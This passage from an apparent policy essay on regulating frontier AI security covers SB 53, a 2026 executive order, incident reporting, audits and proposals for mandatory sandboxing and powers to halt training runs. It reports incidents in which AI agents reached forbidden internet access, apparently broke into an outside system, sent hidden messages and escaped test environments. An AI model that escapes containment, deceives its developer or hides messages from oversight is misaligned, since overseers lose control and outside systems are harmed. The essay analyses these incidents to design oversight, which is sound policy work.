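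Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A full description of a company's defences would help thieves, so some redaction is necessary. The company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. An investigator could therefore check later whether the company made the redactions for security or to conceal a weakness from the public.

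The law treats internal use separately from release. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. These summaries would arrive too late to affect a case like that of OpenAI's long-horizon model, where the company had paused and restored access before it published an account. They may still reveal trends, such as growing difficulty with monitoring.

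Under SB 53, "deploying" a model means making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A developer therefore doesn't have to publish a transparency report before giving a model to a contractor for testing. This is reasonable, since the report should contain the results of such tests, but the contractor's security then depends on the developer's framework and contracts.

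The incident-reporting rule has a larger gap. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But theft of weights or loss of control counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If someone stole a complete frontier model, the developer would have no duty to report it under this rule until the theft led to death or injury.

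The Hugging Face break-in might not have counted either. Another part of the definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A further part covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and the test was not designed to provoke the deception. California could argue that the agents' hidden messages qualified, but OpenAI could reasonably argue that they did not. A better definition would include any confirmed theft of frontier weights and any unauthorised access to an outside system, even if nobody was injured.

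California's attorney general can seek civil penalties, which the legislation tracker BillTrack50 puts at up to $1 million. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework, so the maximum penalty is less than 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue.

SB 53 also does not require an outside audit. A company's framework must describe its approach to using third parties, but the company largely decides their role. The law provides another check by protecting certain employees who report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general. Employees are more likely than outsiders to know that a checkpoint is stored on a poorly protected server.

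New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. An audit requirement fills the clearest gap in California's approach. An annual audit is a good way to check who has access to the weights, whether the company vets its staff and who may stop a training run, but it is less suited to test environments, which change much faster. OpenAI's agents were online within a day of the tests resuming in July, so a clean audit from the previous winter would have given little assurance. An auditor would learn more by checking whether the company tests its own environments before each run and by examining a random sample of the results.

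### Voluntary federal action in 2026

In June 2026, before the summer's break-ins, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. In it, he asked agencies to develop a classified test of whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model", and to design a framework for companies to share such models with the government. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* notes that earlier drafts reportedly gave the government access to a model for 90 days, while the final order allows up to 30.

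Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* explains that the 30 days come before the company gives the model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, rather than before public release. This is earlier than a normal release check but can still be months after the company's own staff start using the model. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* says developers may also ask whether a model still in development qualifies. The answer would be most useful before the company plans its hacking tests.

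Participation is voluntary. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* quotes a clause that says nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing models. The Congressional Research Service warns that major developers may decline to take part, that the government may define covered models too narrowly, and that the review may be too short to find the risks. Researchers at the think tank IAPS add that it is unclear how much of the criteria will be public and that models may become dangerous in fields other than hacking.

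The government has also restricted a model by order, without a general rule. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. Such orders can be quick, but they give developers no standard to prepare for. A company that knew in advance which protections the government would accept could build them before training.

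A presidential memorandum signed three days after the order directs defence and intelligence officials to help industry secure data centres and advanced AI, potentially through joint testing and technical support. This resembles the help that Nevo wants from the state, but on a much smaller scale. The NIST guidance on AI data centres and the joint guidance on control incidents add technical detail but are also voluntary.

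The main White House response after the incidents took the same voluntary approach. AP reported in September that leading technology companies had signed an accord covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An external auditor could improve security if companies let it test their defences and publish the results. But a company that breaks a voluntary accord mainly risks damage to its reputation.

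Members of Congress have proposed binding duties for developers. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026. Like SB 53, it would require a public framework and confidential reports on internal use. It would also shorten the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents to 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would extend reporting to models used only inside a company, including any model that shows, without prompting, that it can greatly speed up AI research.

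These duties would help the government notice incidents but would not require developers to isolate hazardous tests. The shorter deadline would have made little difference for OpenAI, which went public a day after it linked the break-in to its models. A report on the agents' forbidden internet access in May would have been more useful, because there was still time to prevent the attack. Google confirmed its case more than a month after learning of it. A 72-hour deadline could have made it do so much sooner, but only if the definition of an incident covered the intrusion.

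Fist and colleagues would require companies to disclose how they manage risks and incidents, but not the details of their research progress. This division is sensible for security because a regulator can judge whether a company protects its weights without learning the training methods that a thief would want.

### What other industries show

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, examined seven US systems of security rules in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found that effective systems need an authority with enough power and staff, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and credible enforcement. Companies left more gaps in their security where one of these was weak.

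The most useful evidence shows that self-assessment can leave basic security gaps in place. In the early years of its privacy rules, the US health department mostly let hospitals and insurers assess themselves. When it began auditing a sample, it found that many lacked basic protection for electronic records. The Defense Department also let contractors certify their own cybersecurity, and audits in 2019 found that some lacked even multifactor authentication. Many defense contractors now need an independent assessment to win a contract.

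Frontier developers have more money and expertise than a small hospital, so they may assess themselves better. But they also have stronger reasons to hurry. OpenAI and Anthropic both learned in 2026 that their test environments were less isolated than they had believed, so even an honest self-assessment before then would have overstated that isolation.

Independent checks can fail too. In the payment card industry, some approved scanning tools missed known weaknesses, so companies with serious flaws received certificates. An AI auditor who only reads policies and looks for installed products could also miss serious flaws.

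The US government set 18 security objectives for chemical plants, such as deterring theft, and let each plant choose how to meet them. This flexibility suited very different sites, but the government did not review or update its cybersecurity guidance for more than a decade, and some plants found it no longer relevant. The programme's legal authority then expired in 2023. For AI, Congress could write lasting objectives into law, require the regulator to revise its technical guidance every year, and set no expiry date for the regulator's authority.

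The electricity industry is the closest parallel to the September accord. An industry body ran voluntary reliability standards for years, but some companies did not fully follow them. Congress made the standards enforceable in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history. In nuclear power, the regulator can suspend or revoke an operator's licence, and it inspects sites with repeated or serious problems more often. Regulators in most of these industries rarely use their harshest penalties. They usually order a company to fix the problem by a deadline, and the company has a reason to comply because harsher penalties may follow.

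Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that they had too little public data to determine which system produces the best security. Their evidence shows what makes companies comply, but a company can comply fully with a poor rule. They also interviewed relatively few current employees of AI companies.

One design drawn from this work is SAFE-AI, a hypothetical federal system for developers of high-risk models. Creating it would require a new law.

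| | SB 53 | Executive Order 14409 | SAFE-AI proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security clause | Describe and follow the company's own protections for unreleased weights | No minimum for developers | Baseline controls and, for the riskiest models, protection against states |
| Stage | Development, internal use and release | Up to 30 days before sharing with trusted partners | Development and deployment |
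| Developers covered | Above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue for the security clause | Volunteers with covered models | All high-risk developers, with the strictest rules above 10²⁶ operations |
| Verification | Company reports and protected whistleblowers | Government tests of shared models | Inspections, audits and simulated attacks by government teams |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million | None for declining to take part | Fines from $100,000, with a possible cap of 2% of revenue, and suspension of training |

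SAFE-AI would be the strongest of the three, mainly because government teams would attack the developer's systems instead of relying on the developer's description of them. It would also cost the most. Even in its lowest illustrative tier, below 10²³ operations, developers would have to register models and meet baseline standards. That seems unnecessary for small models, and a first law could apply only to the top tier.

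### Mandatory isolation for hazardous tests

A narrower law could require developers to run hazardous tests in a sandbox. This would directly address the failures of 2026, but the law would need careful wording. OpenAI had a sandbox in July, so merely requiring one would not have prevented the break-in.

The rule could combine a fixed procedure with a required result. Before each run, the developer would try to reach an outside address through every available service, and would not start the test if any attempt succeeded. For the most capable models, the developer would also have to show that recent checkpoints had failed to escape in a set number of attempts. The connection check would have revealed the open connection in Anthropic's tests with little effort. The escape test is aimed at cases like OpenAI's, where the way out was a flaw nobody knew about. Neither would guarantee containment,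 so the rule should also require live monitoring and a named person with the authority to end the run.

Lawmakers would have to decide which tests are hazardous. A list of subjects, such as hacking and biology, would have missed the search task behind OpenAI's September incident, so basing the duty on what the model can do would be safer. Any test that lets a highly capable model run code or use tools would then need isolation, even if the task looked harmless.

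For tests at a contractor, the law could make both the developer and the contractor responsible for the connection check, so that neither could assume the other had done it.

Irregular's objection that realistic hacking tests need the internet justifies an exception. A developer could apply to connect a particular test to a short list of addresses. A person would have to monitor the test, and the owners of any systems the model might affect would have to consent. Most tests could probably use a copy of the sites instead, so the developer would have to explain in writing why a copy would not work.

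### Regulating the company instead of each model

A law that applies to one model at a time can miss risks in the systems that a company's models share. For example, OpenAI's package service was available to many agents, and an older model may build the environment in which its successor trains. A law that applies to the whole developer can require good staff vetting, access controls and incident response for all the developer's frontier work. The developer also can't avoid the rules by calling a model experimental or cancelling its release, steps that might reduce its duties in the EU.

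SB 53's main duties depend on a company's revenue as well as the computing power used to train its models. But revenue is a poor guide to security risk. A new company could raise billions of dollars and train a leading model before it had any customers. It would have to report critical incidents and publish a short report when it released the model, but the clause on protecting unreleased weights would not apply to it. Spending on training would be a better criterion, because it grows with the value of the weights a thief could steal.

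Company-wide rules could burden harmless work, such as training a small model to recognise bird calls, which does not need the same precautions as a frontier training run. The law could apply general rules to the company's shared infrastructure and reserve expensive requirements for its most capable models, including those it has not released.

Supervising whole companies also requires skilled regulators. The US health department at one point had only 60 investigators for rules that cover more than a million organisations. Frontier AI has far fewer companies to supervise. The Commerce Department expected at most 15, so 60 investigators would mean four for each. Finding suitable people would be harder than funding them because the companies pay very well, but regulators could borrow specialists. Mitch and colleagues suggest teams from the National Security Agency and CISA, which already test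 the defences of military contractors for free.

### Power to halt a training run

Belfield proposes duties that become stricter as models become more capable. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs. Later they would submit a risk assessment, perhaps as a safety case, and eventually they might need approval before starting. Security requirements would likewise tighten. Companies would at first only have to describe their protections, and later have to meet fixed standards such as RAND's levels. The government could halt runs that broke the rules and restrict the company's access to advanced chips.

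Fines alone may not deter a company in a close race. Under SAFE-AI's example penalties, a critical violation could cost $10 million plus $5 million a day. The suggested cap is 2% of annual revenue, so a company with $20 billion in revenue would pay at most $400 million, which it would reach after 78 days. By then it might have finished most of a 90-day training run, and it might regard the fine as a development cost.

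A halt need not waste the work already done, because the developer can save a checkpoint and resume later. The accelerators may also be usable for other work in the meantime. But a company could lose its lead if it had to pause for several weeks at the wrong time, so the law should list the grounds for a halt. These could include training without notifying the government, refusing an inspection, or failing to close a known route to the weights by a deadline. SAFE-AI suggests 30 days to fix critical failures, which is too long for an open route to the weights, since a thief might need only days to copy them.

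A regulator could not react fast enough to stop an escape in progress, so that job has to remain with the company's monitors and systems such as Control Room. The regulator would make sure that these exist and work, and would keep a run stopped if the company wanted to restart it before fixing the cause.

A government could also abuse the power, for example against a company whose chief executive had criticised the president. SAFE-AI would give major enforcement decisions to a five-member board that the president appoints and the Senate confirms. The board would provide some protection, but the law should also require written reasons and allow a quick court appeal. The court would need to hear some evidence in private, because the reasons might describe a weakness the company had not yet fixed.

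Approval before every run is harder to justify for now. OpenAI doubts that safety cases for AI can soon match those in aviation, and a regulator would have even less experience judging them. Delays would also encourage evasion. Mitch and colleagues found that when the government took too long to authorise cloud services, some agencies used uncertified ones. AI developers might similarly divide a large run into smaller ones or move it abroad. The government could begin with advance notice, inspections and a narrow power to halt unsafe runs. It could then require approval only once it has shown it can assess a run in weeks rather than months.
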